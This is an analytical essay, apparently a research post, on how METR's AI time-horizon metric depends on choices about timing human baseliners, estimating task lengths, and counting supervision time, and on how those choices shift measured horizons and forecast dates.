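| 1 hour | 99% | 59 minutes |
| 4 hours | 80% | 3.0 hours |
| 8 hours | 50% | 4.1 hours |
| 16 hours | 20% | 5.0 hours |
| 32 hours | 5% | 5.7 hours |

The recorded length is almost the full length for the one-hour task, but only about half of it for the eight-hour task. A 32-hour task is four times as long as an eight-hour one, but its recorded length is only 1.4 times as long. With an eight-hour limit, no recorded length can exceed eight hours.

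Only the fastest 5% of people finish the 32-hour task in time, so its recorded length is based on unusually fast people, while the recorded length of the one-hour task is based on nearly everyone. This difference would arise even if METR assigned people to tasks at random.

METR's real scale is less compressed than this because it goes up to 30 hours and includes estimates for many of the longest tasks. But the bias probably runs in the same direction wherever METR relies on successful attempts. Kwa and colleagues note that they may therefore be underestimating how fast models improve, since the time horizons of better models depend more on the long tasks.

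### A human time horizon of 1.5 hours

METR can also fit its curve to the baseliners' successes and failures, as if they were a model. METR paid people for up to eight hours per task, so Kwa and colleagues expected a human time horizon of about eight hours. The result was about 90 minutes, less than o3's 110 minutes.

Taken literally, the 90-minute figure would mean that skilled professionals fail half of all 90-minute tasks, even when they can spend more than five times that long on them. Kwa and colleagues think this figure is artificially low because many of the failures seemed to result from the pay scheme. They also warn against comparing it directly with the models' horizons.

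The bias in the task lengths probably explains part of the gap too. In the model above, half of the people finish the eight-hour task, but its recorded length is 4.1 hours. METR's method would therefore give a human horizon of about four hours even if nobody gave up early. Early quitting, missing expertise and faulty tasks would have to explain the rest of the drop, from about four hours to 1.5. In this model, an AI that did as well as people given eight hours would also get a horizon of about four hours, so eight hours would be too high a horizon to treat as human-level.

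#### Comparing success rates at each length

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that METR should compare models with the baseliners' own success rates. Suppose people succeed at 30% of eight-hour tasks and an AI succeeds at 40%. METR's 50% rule puts the AI's horizon below eight hours, even though the AI does better than people at that length. The post proposes a horizon based on where the AI's success curve crosses the human one. It acknowledges that METR distrusts the human data because the baseliners had poor incentives, but argues that even imperfect data is a better guide to human-level ability than a fixed success rate. On this measure, it expected models to reach human level in roughly 2026 or 2027.

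It's reasonable to want people and AI held to the same standard of reliability. The crossing point is very unstable, however. If the AI and the people both follow curves of METR's type, the curves cross at the length t* given by

log t* = (β_A log h_A − β_H log h_H) / (β_A − β_H)

Here h_A and β_A are the AI's horizon and slope, and h_H and β_H are the human ones. If the two slopes are similar, the denominator is close to zero and t* can take almost any value. For example, suppose the human horizon is 90 minutes with a slope of 0.5, and the AI's horizon is 290 minutes, like Claude Opus 4.5's. The curves cross at about 1,700 hours if the AI's slope is 0.6, and at about 580,000 hours if it is 0.55.

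*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* reports that Opus 4.5 had roughly caught up with METR's baseliners. The horizon in the title is more than 800,000 years. If well-paid people did about twice as well as the baseliners on the longest tasks, the model's horizon would be 35.9 minutes. That assumption changes the predicted date for reaching human level much less, from early to late 2026.

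A measure that can fall from 800,000 years to 36 minutes because of one assumption about pay is of little use for estimating a model's horizon. The disagreement is good evidence that METR needs better data on how often people succeed. It would especially help to know how many people worked the full eight hours before failing and how many left much earlier.

GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about a working week is far above both 1.5 and eight hours. But this doesn't show how it compares with people on tasks that long, because a task's estimated length doesn't include the share of people who would succeed at it.

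### From timed to estimated lengths

Failures greatly increase the hours needed to time long tasks. If half the attempts fail after people have used all their time, each successful time requires two full attempts on average. The earlier calculation of 3,200 hours for two baselines on each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours would become 6,400 hours. If only one attempt in five succeeded, it would become 16,000 hours.

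METR has relied more on estimates as its tasks have become longer. About 12% of the task lengths in TH1 were estimates, as were 29% of those in the 228 tasks that Fithian analyzed and most of those in TH2, the collection from Kinniment and colleagues. METR's January 2026 update reports measured times for 6 of the 14 tasks of eight hours or more in TH1, but only 5 of the 31 in TH1.1.

Even the six measured tasks in TH1 may be weak evidence of how long people take to finish long tasks. Seven of the 14 tasks came from RE-Bench, where the time is fixed in advance at eight hours. If most of the six come from RE-Bench, METR had timed hardly anyone finishing a task of more than eight hours.

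For the 21 estimates in TH1, the researchers used whatever evidence they had, including successful times on similar tasks and test runs that hadn't followed METR's strict rules for baselines. Both have weaknesses. METR's own staff did many of the test runs, and they may have known more about the tasks than a contractor would, or worked more slowly because they were looking for faults in the task. The times on similar tasks come from successful attempts, so an estimate based on them can have the same bias towards short lengths.

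For TH1.1, METR also revised the human times of 26 of the 155 tasks it kept from TH1.

#### Narrower error margins without more timing

With TH1, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate. With TH1.1, it was 2.3 times the estimate. METR attributes the decrease to the larger task collection.

METR calculates these intervals by repeatedly drawing task families, tasks and AI attempts at random and refitting the curve each time. This allows for the chance that the collection contains unusually easy or hard tasks. But each task keeps the same human length in every draw, whether METR measured or estimated it. The interval for Opus 4.5 therefore became much narrower even though METR had one fewer measured time among the long tasks.

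If a researcher consistently estimates 16 hours for tasks that take eight, adding more of those estimates narrows the interval around the wrong number. Kwa's January note reports a similar concern from Tom Cunningham, a colleague at METR. Most of the longer tasks have no baselines, so a consistent error in their estimated lengths could lead METR to misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025.

Mixing measured and estimated lengths could cause an error of this sort. In the simple model above, a task that takes a typical person eight hours gets a length of 4.1 hours if METR times it, but a careful estimator might correctly put it at eight. As models improve, their horizons move from a range where METR measured most task lengths to one where it estimated most of them. A model's horizon could then gain up to one extra doubling, equal to 3.6 months of progress at the latest pace, without any extra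 ability. The effect would be smaller if the estimates were also too short.

### What an estimator has to assume

A stopwatch makes the evaluator choose a start and an end, but someone who estimates a length can leave both vague. Suppose METR asks a specialist how long it would take to train a small model to a certain accuracy. The specialist might think of the work like this:

| Part of the work | Hours |
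|---|---|
| Writing and running the approach that works | 10 |
| Learning the code and tools | 4 |
| Waiting for training runs | 6 |
| Trying approaches that don't work | 7 |
| Testing and documenting the result | 3 |

Ten hours and 30 hours are both honest answers to the question. The ten-hour estimate assumes someone who already knows the tools, chooses the right approach immediately and stops as soon as the model reaches the target. The 30-hour estimate counts all the time spent, including learning the tools, trying approaches that fail and continuing to work after the model reaches the target. The choice between them changes the time horizon as much as nearly six months of progress would at the latest pace.

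Failed approaches are especially easy to overlook when estimating a task's length. The task's designer nearly always knows the solution, and someone who knows it may count only the steps that lead to it. A timed baseliner has to find the solution, so their time includes any failed attempts.

The estimator also has to decide how to account for people who would fail. "A skilled person" could mean someone certain to succeed, which would match METR's timed lengths. It could also mean the typical member of a group in which half would get stuck, which is closer to what survival analysis measures. If METR doesn't specify which it wants, two estimators can agree about the work involved and still give very different numbers.

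#### Checking estimates against the clock

People often underestimate how long their own projects will take, which psychologists call the planning fallacy. The evidence doesn't support correcting for this by increasing all of METR's estimates by the same percentage. On the six SWE-bench Verified tasks that METR timed, only the estimates for easy tasks were much too low. All six took less than three hours, so they can't show how accurate estimates are for a week of work.

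METR could test estimates on tasks it has already timed. Of the 169 tasks that Kwa and colleagues count in TH1, 148 have baselines. METR could ask new estimators how long these tasks take, without showing them the measured times, and check whether their errors grow as tasks get longer. It would have to allow for the bias in the measured times, since accurate estimates would look too long on tasks that many people failed. The test would also be weakest for the longest tasks, because METR has few measured times for them.

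#### Asking language models

Estimates from language models are much cheaper than those from specialists. *WeirdML Time Horizons* bases its horizons on language-model estimates and reports that a single curve fits those horizons remarkably well for models from June 2023 to February 2026.

A good fit is only weak evidence that the estimated hours are right, because the curve would fit equally well if every estimate were four times too high. The models might also give longer estimates for tasks that they would struggle with themselves. Estimated length would then predict AI success well even if those tasks don't take people especially long.

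In early 2026, WeirdML horizons were doubling about every five months, fairly close to METR's rate, but were almost four times as long as METR's. Errors in the estimated task lengths could account for the whole gap. If every estimate were three to eight times too high, as three of them appear to be from the author's own figures, the corrected WeirdML horizons would be between half and 1.3 times METR's. Three tasks are too few to justify that correction, and the two collections also contain different kinds of work.

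#### Asking the people who do the work

Workers could also estimate how long their own tasks take. This would be practical for the many jobs outside software that METR doesn't cover. The workers would often have done the same task many times, and they would be less likely than an outsider to overlook time spent checking and waiting.

But their answers would normally be high-context times, which can be much shorter than a contractor's. A survey would also need to ask how long a capable newcomer would take, though experienced workers may find that much harder to judge.

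## Human time spent specifying, checking and correcting AI work

METR times a person and scores an AI agent on the same task, with each working alone. At work, the two usually share the job. Someone writes a request, waits, reads what the agent produced, and then repairs it or starts again. The time this takes does not affect the agent's time horizon.

In an evaluation, METR's task designers write the request, a program does most of the checking, and nobody repairs a failed attempt. The horizon formula doesn't include time spent specifying, checking or correcting work. This doesn't matter when comparing two models on the same tasks, but it does when estimating how much labor a model would save, because an agent can complete half of all two-hour tasks and still take more of its user's time than it saves.

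### When handing over a task saves time

Suppose a person could do a task alone in t minutes. If they give it to an agent, they spend s minutes specifying what they want and v minutes checking the result, whatever happens. With probability p the result is good and they are done. Otherwise they spend another c minutes correcting or redoing it. On average, handing over the task saves time if

s + v + (1 − p)·c < t

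For a two-hour task and an agent with a two-hour horizon, t = 120 and p = 0.5. If specifying takes 10 minutes, checking takes 20, and the person does the whole task by hand after a failure (c = 120), the expected human time is 10 + 20 + 0.5 × 120 = 90 minutes, a saving of half an hour. If checking takes 50 minutes instead, the expected time is 120 minutes and the person saves nothing.

Whenever failure means starting over, c equals t and the condition becomes (s + v)/t < p. In words, specifying and checking must take a smaller share of t than the agent's success rate. For the agent in the earlier examples, with h = 2 hours and β = 0.6, this gives a longest task worth handing over:

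- about seven hours, if specifying and checking take a quarter of t
- two hours, if they take half of t
- about 24 minutes, if they take 80% of t.

The first and last of these limits are less certain. In the January 2026 note for METR, Kwa points out that the fitted curve has only two parameters, so the horizons at 20% or 80% success aren't independent measurements.

The condition leaves out time spent waiting for the agent, which is right if the person does something else while it works. If they only wait, that time should be added to the left-hand side.

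In this condition, t is how long the work would take the person who would otherwise do it, often a maintainer rather than a newcomer. METR's Issue 1 took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. If contractor time is the better predictor of our agent's success, the agent would have about a 58% chance of fixing the issue. The maintainer would then save time only if writing the request and checking the fix took less than three minutes in total.

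#### Better agents and harder failures

A longer horizon raises p, but the time saved grows much more slowly than the horizon. The table uses the same two-hour task, with s = 10, v = 20 and c = 120, and METR's curve with β = 0.6.

| Agent's horizon | Success on the two-hour task | Expected human time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 35% | 108 min | 1.1 times |
| 2 hours | 50% | 90 min | 1.3 times |
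| 4 hours | 65% | 73 min | 1.7 times |
| 8 hours | 77% | 58 min | 2.1 times |
| 40 hours | 93% | 38 min | 3.1 times |

Between the second row and the last, the horizon grows 20-fold but the speed-up only a little more than doubles. The speed-up can never exceed fourfold, because the person still spends 30 minutes specifying and checking. People can get more out of a better agent by giving it bigger jobs, provided checking a week of work takes much less than a week.

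The human time each failure takes, c, may also change. Repairs can be quick. METR estimated 26 minutes for patches that had passed the tests. With c = 40, the first example takes 50 minutes instead of 90. But Kwa expects that an agent needing half as many interventions will probably fail in more complex ways, so each intervention will take more labor. If the failure rate halves and c doubles, the two changes cancel.

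Asking the agent to try again is another option. If attempts were independent, a second request that takes 30 minutes would have a 50% chance of saving two hours. But agents tend to repeat their results. Near its time horizon, GPT-5 always solves a third of tasks, never solves another third and sometimes solves the rest. If an agent with that split succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, then after one failure it has only a one-in-six chance of succeeding on the next attempt. The second request then takes 30 minutes and saves 20 on average. A better-written request might improve the odds.

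### Errors that the check misses

So far, the person has noticed every failure. Let m be the share of failed results that get past the check, and d the time someone eventually spends on each one when the fault comes to light. The condition becomes

s + v + (1 − p)·[(1 − m)·c + m·d] < t

Suppose the 20-minute check misses one bad result in five, and each of those later takes eight hours to trace and repair. The expected cost rises from 90 to 126 minutes, so handing over the task now loses 6 minutes. Ten more minutes of checking would be worthwhile if they halved the share of missed errors, because the cost would fall to 118 minutes. (People miss their own mistakes too, and a strict comparison would add the cost of those to the right-hand side.)

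When checking is impractical and mistakes are serious, p has to be very high. If nobody checks the result and a fault loses 100 hours of work, our two-hour task is worth handing over only if the agent succeeds more than 98% of the time. Kwa likewise writes that some tasks need success rates of 98% or more to be worth automating, because reliability is critical and the results are hard to verify.

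METR can't measure horizons at 99% reliability. Kwa estimates that doing so would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, whereas TH1.1 has 228 tasks in total. The measurement would also require that far fewer than 1% of the tasks be faulty. If 2% were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

### The 2025 trial with experienced developers

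Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) measured human time directly in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, the METR trial mentioned earlier in which AI tools slowed people down. Sixteen developers completed 246 issues in large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They listed the issues and forecast how long each would take, and then a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI on each one. Most of those who used AI worked in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

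The developers reported their own working time, including any revisions after a colleague reviewed the code, so the end boundary was much stricter than passing a set of tests. Issues took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval: 2 to 39%).

METR staff labeled screen recordings to measure how developers spent their time. In 44 usable recordings of issues where AI was allowed, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it. They also spent time writing prompts. Compared with issues where AI was not allowed, they were idle somewhat more and spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up.

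Reviewing and waiting can't account for the whole slowdown. If an issue takes 19% longer, about 16% of the time spent on it is extra, but those two activities took only 13%. Prompting, idle time or additional coding must make up the rest, even if AI saved no coding time. The comparison is rough because the recordings cover only part of the trial.

Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Assuming they wrote the code by hand after every rejection, AI could save time only if prompting and checking took less than 44% of the time needed to write the code without it. The real limit was probably lower, because accepted code still needed work. Every developer reported having to modify AI code, and 56% said they often made major changes. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve an issue with AI, then undid all the changes and wrote the code unaided.

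There was little sign that faults were reaching the reviewers. Revisions after review took an average of 15 minutes with AI and 9 without, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Three quarters of the developers said they read every line the AI wrote, which helps keep m low but raises v.

#### What the developers expected

Nobody can know p, v or c before handing over a task, so people have to guess. The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts were further off. On average, economists forecast a 39% cut and machine learning researchers forecast 38%.

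The developers could roughly rank tasks by how much AI would help, but they set the cutoff for using it too low. AI didn't slow them down on issues where they expected it to save at least a third of their time, and it slowed them down most where they expected it to help least.

The developers also knew the code well, which left AI less time to save. Becker and colleagues found moderate evidence that AI slowed them down more on the kinds of task they knew well. But one developer, who was using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when code changes) for the first time, estimated that the job would have taken three more hours without AI.

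Using AI on pieces of an issue is different from handing over the whole issue and checking the result at the end. The models also had time horizons of about an hour or less. The 19% slowdown is good evidence that supervision can take more time than the AI saves, but it doesn't show how often that happens with current agents.

### The follow-up and its missing tasks

The larger follow-up trial by METR (2026) covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero change.

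The trial lost tasks as well as developers who refused to work without AI. Between 30 and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. Another completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. AI saves the most time on the missing tasks, so METR thinks the measured savings are probably too small.

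A reanalysis fits this account. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speed-up of 6% over the whole sample and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If developers withheld many tasks like these, the average speed-up over all their work would be higher than 6%, but the estimates don't show how much higher because nobody observed the withheld tasks.

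Working on several jobs at once also distorted the timing. If someone starts two agents at 9:00, spends 30 minutes on each job and finishes both at 10:00, timing each job from start to finish gives a total of two hours, although the person worked for only one.

In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR still thinks the new data suggest that recent models speed developers up materially. The direction is plausible because the estimate went from a 19% slowdown for the original group to an 18% time saving for the developers who returned, and the main known bias makes the saving look too small. METR considers the data only very weak evidence for the size of the change.

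### Estimating time saved from transcripts

Coding agents save transcripts of their sessions, and studying these costs much less than running a randomized trial. METR (2026) analyzed 5,305 transcripts from seven members of its technical staff who used Claude Code in January 2026. For each person and day, the analysis divided the estimated time the work would have taken without AI by the time the person spent working with Claude Code. The resulting time savings factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13.

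Both halves of this ratio depend on how time is measured. To measure time with AI, the analysis divided the day into ten-minute windows and counted every window in which the person typed at least one message. It counted each window only once even if several sessions were running, which avoids the double counting in the follow-up trial. But checking often involves no typing. Someone who sends a request at 10:01 and reads the result until they reply at 10:41 is counted as working for 20 minutes, although they may have been working for 40. A short message that takes 30 seconds counts as ten minutes.

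GPT-5 estimated the time without AI by reading a shortened transcript and judging how long an experienced engineer with full context would need. METR told it to count only successful output. Failed requests, abandoned plans, setting up the agent and fixing trivial bugs that the agent had introduced counted as zero. The person's typing during failed sessions still counted as time with AI, so the ratio includes some of the time lost to failure, but it omits any work the person then did by hand outside Claude Code.

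METR compared GPT-5's estimates with 34 human ones. The two were typically within a factor of two or three of each other, and most of GPT-5's were longer. Several staff members also estimated their own daily savings, and every answer was below the calculated factor. These self-estimates are weak evidence, because developers in the 2025 trial were very wrong about their own savings, but both comparisons suggest that the calculated factors are too high.

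#### Tasks nobody would have done by hand

A large time savings factor can also come from work that wasn't worth much. If a tool would take ten hours to build by hand and takes one hour with an agent, the factor is ten. But if the person would never have built it by hand, the agent hasn't saved them any of the ten hours, and they have spent one hour they otherwise wouldn't have. The right-hand side of the delegation condition should then be the tool's value to them, which may be far less than the value of ten hours of their time.

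People often seem to use AI for work they wouldn't have done without it. In a sample of eight code changes by one METR employee, 3.5 were work of this kind, and they made up about 47% of the estimated time all eight would have taken without AI. Epoch AI says that engineers working on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, would also have built less or built differently without AI, so its estimate of the effort is an upper bound on the time saved.

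The transcripts also cover only part of the working day. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding, which AI makes four times faster, and four hours in meetings, where it saves no time. Without AI, the day's output would have taken 20 hours instead of eight, so the overall speed-up is 2.5 times. For these reasons, METR treats the time-saving factors as a soft upper bound on each person's real productivity gain.

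The person with the highest factor ran at least 2.3 main agents at once on average, compared with 1.05 to 1.52 for the others. Running several agents lets a person work with one while waiting for another, but METR can't tell from seven people whether doing so caused the higher factor. Someone running many agents may also be giving them less valuable jobs.

### How often agents finish without help

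OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, examined how often coding agents complete research tasks from OpenAI's staff without human intervention. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), among tasks that would take a person an estimated two to four hours, agents completed 46% without intervention in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

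On a three-hour task, raising the success rate from 23% to 46% would increase the time a person can spend on specifying and checking without losing time overall from 41 minutes to 83, if every failed task had to be redone by hand. That assumption is too pessimistic, because people can often rescue an attempt with a correction or two. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), an earlier report in the series, found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had involved at least one intervention. The delegation condition depends on how long these interventions took, which a count of them doesn't measure.

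The rise from 23% to 46% may also come partly from changes in what staff delegate. The September report describes researchers handing over more high-level and longer tasks, and much more technical help and monitoring of training runs. Success varies widely by type of work, with EconoTimes reporting 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs finished models. If staff delegated only these two types of work, and monitoring grew from 10% to 50% of tasks, the overall success rate would rise from 30% to 52% without any improvement in the agents.

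Comparing tasks of similar length removes some of this problem, but it would still group a two-hour monitoring job with a two-hour coding job. The mix could also have shifted towards harder requests, in which case the figures understate how much the agents improved. Keeping the mix of tasks at its March proportions would help to separate changes in the requests from changes in the agents.

The success rates are estimates. For the September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded, and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. If the uncertain cases were mostly failures, the published rates are too high.

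Even so, 46% is far below what a time horizon would predict. For a model with a 40-hour horizon, like GPT-6 Astra, METR's curve with β = 0.6 predicts about 90% success on a three-hour task. Researchers may have used weaker models for some of the work, and their requests are unlikely to be as self-contained as METR's tasks. Researchers can also step in because they have changed their minds or want a different approach, even when the agent would have finished.

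### Reading difficulty as time saved

METR describes the horizon as a measure of task difficulty, and Kwa warns that a 50% horizon of X hours doesn't mean people can delegate tasks shorter than X hours. On this view, the horizon excludes supervision time because it was never meant to measure time saved. Kwa says that converting it into a speed-up for research would require separate and much richer data, such as screen recordings that show how people divide their time when they work with an AI.

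Critics answer that readers still use the time horizon as a measure of time saved. METR knows that misreadings are common. Kwa wrote the note partly in response to them, and the Progress Report recommends an MIT Technology Review article on frequent misunderstandings of the metric.

Some of METR's language encourages this reading. Kwa's definition refers to the amount of human labor an AI can "replace", and it's natural to assume that replacing two hours of labor saves somebody two hours. Kinniment and colleagues also present METR's November 2026 results as evidence relevant to how much AI is accelerating AI research, which depends in large part on how much time people save.

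METR's defense is sound as a matter of definition, since a measure of difficulty can leave out supervision. But anyone who uses horizons to forecast savings needs to get s, v and c from another source, and these vary a great deal even within one organization. The seven METR employees used the same tool in the same month, and their time savings factors differed almost ninefold.

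## How the choices change the level and the trend

When an evaluator changes the rules for timing people, every task gets a new length, but the AI agents' successes and failures stay the same. The effect on time horizons therefore depends only on how the new lengths relate to the old ones. The change can affect the level, which is the size of a given model's horizon, or the trend, which is how fast horizons grow from model to model.

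Most timing choices have roughly one of three effects on task lengths: they multiply every length by the same factor, add or remove a fixed number of minutes, or stretch long tasks more than short ones. The calculations below assume that an agent's 50% point moves with the relabelled tasks. For example, if an agent succeeds half the time on tasks measured at two hours under the old rules and three hours under the new ones, its horizon rises from two hours to three.

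### One factor for every task

Suppose new rules multiply every task length by k. Each horizon h then becomes h′ = k·h, or in logarithms:

log₂ h′ = log₂ h + log₂ k

Multiplying every horizon by the same factor k moves every point on METR's logarithmic plot up or down by the same distance, so the slope of the trend line doesn't change. If three models released seven months apart have horizons of 1, 2 and 4 hours, k = 1.5 changes these to 1.5, 3 and 6 hours, and the horizon still doubles every seven months.

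In a January 2026 note for METR, Kwa thought three conventions could change horizons by a factor of more than 1.25: how skilled the baseliners are, what to do with failed attempts, and how to average the successful ones.

The choice of average comes closest to changing task lengths by a constant factor. Kwa put the ordinary average about 25% above the geometric mean, and the spread in people's times explains the gap. METR estimated in March 2026 that the natural logarithms of baseline times have a standard deviation of 0.78 around a task's true length, with no clear difference between short and long tasks. With four log-normal times per task, that spread makes the ordinary average about 26% larger than the geometric mean. Tasks with only one successful baseline have the same length under either rule, so the factor isn't exactly constant, but the discrepancy is at most about a third of a doubling.

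The other two conventions are constant factors only if more skilled baseliners are faster by the same proportion on every task and failures shorten all recorded lengths by the same proportion. *WeirdML Time Horizons* similarly assumes that AI help for baseliners would affect the level more than the doubling time, which is reasonable if the help speeds up short and long tasks about equally.

### A fixed number of minutes

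Suppose METR subtracted five minutes of reading and submission time from every task. A 10-minute horizon would fall to 5 minutes, and an eight-hour horizon would fall from 480 minutes to 475.

| | Start | End | Growth | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With overhead | 10 min | 480 min | 48-fold | 5.6 |
| Without overhead | 5 min | 475 min | 95-fold | 6.6 |

The calendar time between the two models is the same, so the doubling time falls by 15%. A seven-month doubling time would become about six months.

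This effect has almost disappeared at current horizons. Between o3's horizon of 110 minutes and a horizon of one 40-hour work week, removing five minutes from each shortens the doubling time by only about 1%.

Overhead could still distort comparisons with the early years. The SWAA times already exclude reading the general instructions, so METR would subtract the five minutes only from longer tasks. GPT-2's horizon would stay at 2 seconds, the horizon of GPT-4's November 2023 version would fall from 8.6 minutes to 3.6, and o3's would fall from 110 minutes to 105. Total growth from GPT-2 to o3 would hardly change, at 11.6 doublings instead of 11.7. But growth from that version of GPT-4 to o3 would rise from 3.7 doublings to 4.9, and growth from GPT-2 to that version would fall by about the same amount. Including overhead can therefore hide some acceleration while barely changing the long-run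 trend.

Five minutes is a lot for tasks of this length, though it is within the range METR saw in its recordings. The calculation is also approximate because subtracting a constant changes the shape of the success curve. METR would have to refit the curve to find the exact horizons.

### Stretching long tasks more than short ones

A rule can also change long and short tasks by different proportions across the whole scale. A simple version gives a task of length t the new length

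t′ = a·t^γ

where a and γ are constants. When γ is 1, this is just a constant factor. When γ is 2, every doubling of the old length becomes a quadrupling of the new one.

An agent's horizon changes in the same way, so

log h′ = log a + γ·log h

The constant a moves the whole trend line up or down, and γ multiplies its slope. If the old doubling time was D, the new one is D/γ.

For this kind of change, the 50% point moves exactly as assumed. The gap between the logarithms of horizon and task length becomes γ times larger, so changing the slope parameter from β to β/γ keeps the predicted success rate on every task the same. The AI results therefore fit the old and new lengths equally well, and no amount of data on AI successes could show which lengths are right.

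Nguyen and Fithian also estimated a score for each AI's ability from its pattern of successes, without using human times. After they rescaled these scores to match METR's plot, the two were almost identical. This is good evidence that METR's trend reflects steady differences in what the AIs can do. But the rescaling needed two numbers from METR's plot, one for the level and one for the slope, which correspond to a and γ. The ability scores therefore can't confirm that the horizon doubles every four months rather than every seven.

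The scores on METR's tasks also show how much the doubling time depends on how long people take on the tasks. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* points out that o3 scored 66%, GPT-5 70% and Claude Opus 4.5 75%, yet Opus 4.5 has roughly three times o3's horizon. The nine-point difference in scores becomes a threefold difference in horizon only because of the task lengths, which are set by human completion times.

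SWE-bench Verified is the clearest case where γ may be far from 1. If timing were the only reason its doubling time was 70 days rather than the 143 days on METR's own tasks, γ would be 143/70, or about 2. The six tasks that METR timed itself suggest a γ of about 2.5.

### From errors in hours to errors in dates

Multiplying the level by k shifts the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by D·log₂ k, where D is the doubling time. The table compares the original doubling time of seven months with the 3.6 months from the newest task collection, which Kinniment and colleagues introduced.

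| Error in the level | Doublings | Change in date, D = 7 months | Change in date, D = 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 0.3 | 2 months | 1 month |
| 2 times | 1 | 7 months | 4 months |
| 2.3 times | 1.2 | 8 months | 4 months |
| 10 times | 3.3 | 23 months | 12 months |

A given error in the level matters less when horizons grow faster. Kwa and colleagues used this kind of reasoning in 2025 to defend their forecast. They wrote that even if their measurements were wrong by a factor of ten, the trend still predicted that within a decade agents would complete a large share of software tasks that take people days or weeks.

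The kind of task can affect the measured horizon more than any of the timing conventions on Kwa's list. Kwa reports in his note that horizons were 40 to 100 times lower for visual computer use than for software and research tasks. If horizons double every 3.6 months, that gap equals 19 to 24 months of progress.

Unlike an error in the level, an error in the trend has a larger effect the further ahead the forecast goes. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about 40 hours is two doublings short of a working month (167 hours), so a 20% error in the doubling time would change the forecast date for reaching it by only about six weeks. A working year (2,000 hours) is 5.6 doublings away, and the same error would change that date by four months, about as much as a 2.3-fold error in the level.

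Kwa and colleagues' central forecast for a one-month time horizon was mid-2029. Two doublings from GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours would take about seven months at the latest pace, which puts the date around mid-2027. The two-year difference comes mostly from the faster trend. At the original doubling time, a tenfold error in the level would shift the date by as much.

It also matters whether each doubling takes as long as the one before. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four reasonable growth curves to the TH1.1 data. All four matched the data almost equally well and gave similar results for the past, but their forecasts differed widely. Kwa's note gives a more extreme example. In the AI Futures timelines model, one setting controls how much each successive doubling speeds up. Changing it moves the predicted date of the first AI that can automate coding anywhere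 from 2028 to 2050.

### What the original sensitivity analysis tested

Kwa and colleagues tested how much different kinds of uncertainty affected their forecast of when AI will reach a one-month time horizon. For each kind, they changed the data at random 10,000 times and recalculated the date each time. They varied which tasks and models were in the sample, the results of individual AI runs, and the settings for weighting the tasks and fitting the curve. They also multiplied every task length by a random factor drawn from the observed spread of baseline times.

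The forecast was fairly stable. Its 80% interval was about two years wide, because few variations gave growth much slower than one doubling every eight months. According to Kwa's note, random noise in the human times also had little effect on the results.

This is good evidence about independent errors, but errors caused by a rule about where a task starts or ends aren't independent. If METR overestimates one task and underestimates another of similar length, the errors tend to cancel out. But leaving the time spent on failed approaches out of every long estimate makes all of those estimates too low, so those errors don't cancel out. Kwa and colleagues acknowledged that systematic biases might affect the forecast more than the sources of error they analyzed.

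Errors at the short end of the scale can matter too. Kwa writes that the slope is pretty similar whether GPT-2's horizon is 0.5 seconds or 3 seconds. Between GPT-2 and o3 alone, the horizon doubles 13.7 times if GPT-2 starts at 0.5 seconds and 11.1 times if it starts at 3 seconds, a difference of about a fifth. A line fitted to all the models should move less, but GPT-2 has a lot of influence on the slope because it is the earliest point.

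### Random errors and the newest models

In a March 2026 note, METR estimated that 80% of individual baselines are within about three times the task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates are within four times. The geometric mean of several baselines is more accurate than a single baseline.

Noise in the length estimates matters most for the longest tasks. METR will mistakenly estimate that some ten-hour tasks take 20 or 30 hours, and these will be among the longest in the collection. An agent that solves them will appear able to do 30-hour tasks. The collection ends at about 30 hours, so it has few longer tasks with underestimated lengths to offset this error.

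METR estimated the size of the bias with a method called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". It added more noise to the task lengths, refitted the curve and recorded how much the horizons changed. It then extrapolated backwards from these changes to estimate what the horizons would be without noise. With METR's usual curve, the correction reduced Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about 7 hours and 40 minutes. Across several versions of the analysis, the reduction was roughly 25 to 40%.

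The method is very uncertain because nobody can check the extrapolation against noise-free data. When METR added about as much noise as the lengths already contain, the horizon rose by between 0% and 150%. The size of the correction also depends on the curve. The correction was only 6% when METR gave every model the same slope, though the horizon before correction was lower in that version.

As a simpler check, METR also treated every task longer than eight hours as exactly eight hours long. Recent models' horizons fell by 10 to 15%, and older models' by less. Some horizons remained above eight hours, so a few tasks with badly overestimated lengths can't be the only reason for horizons that long.

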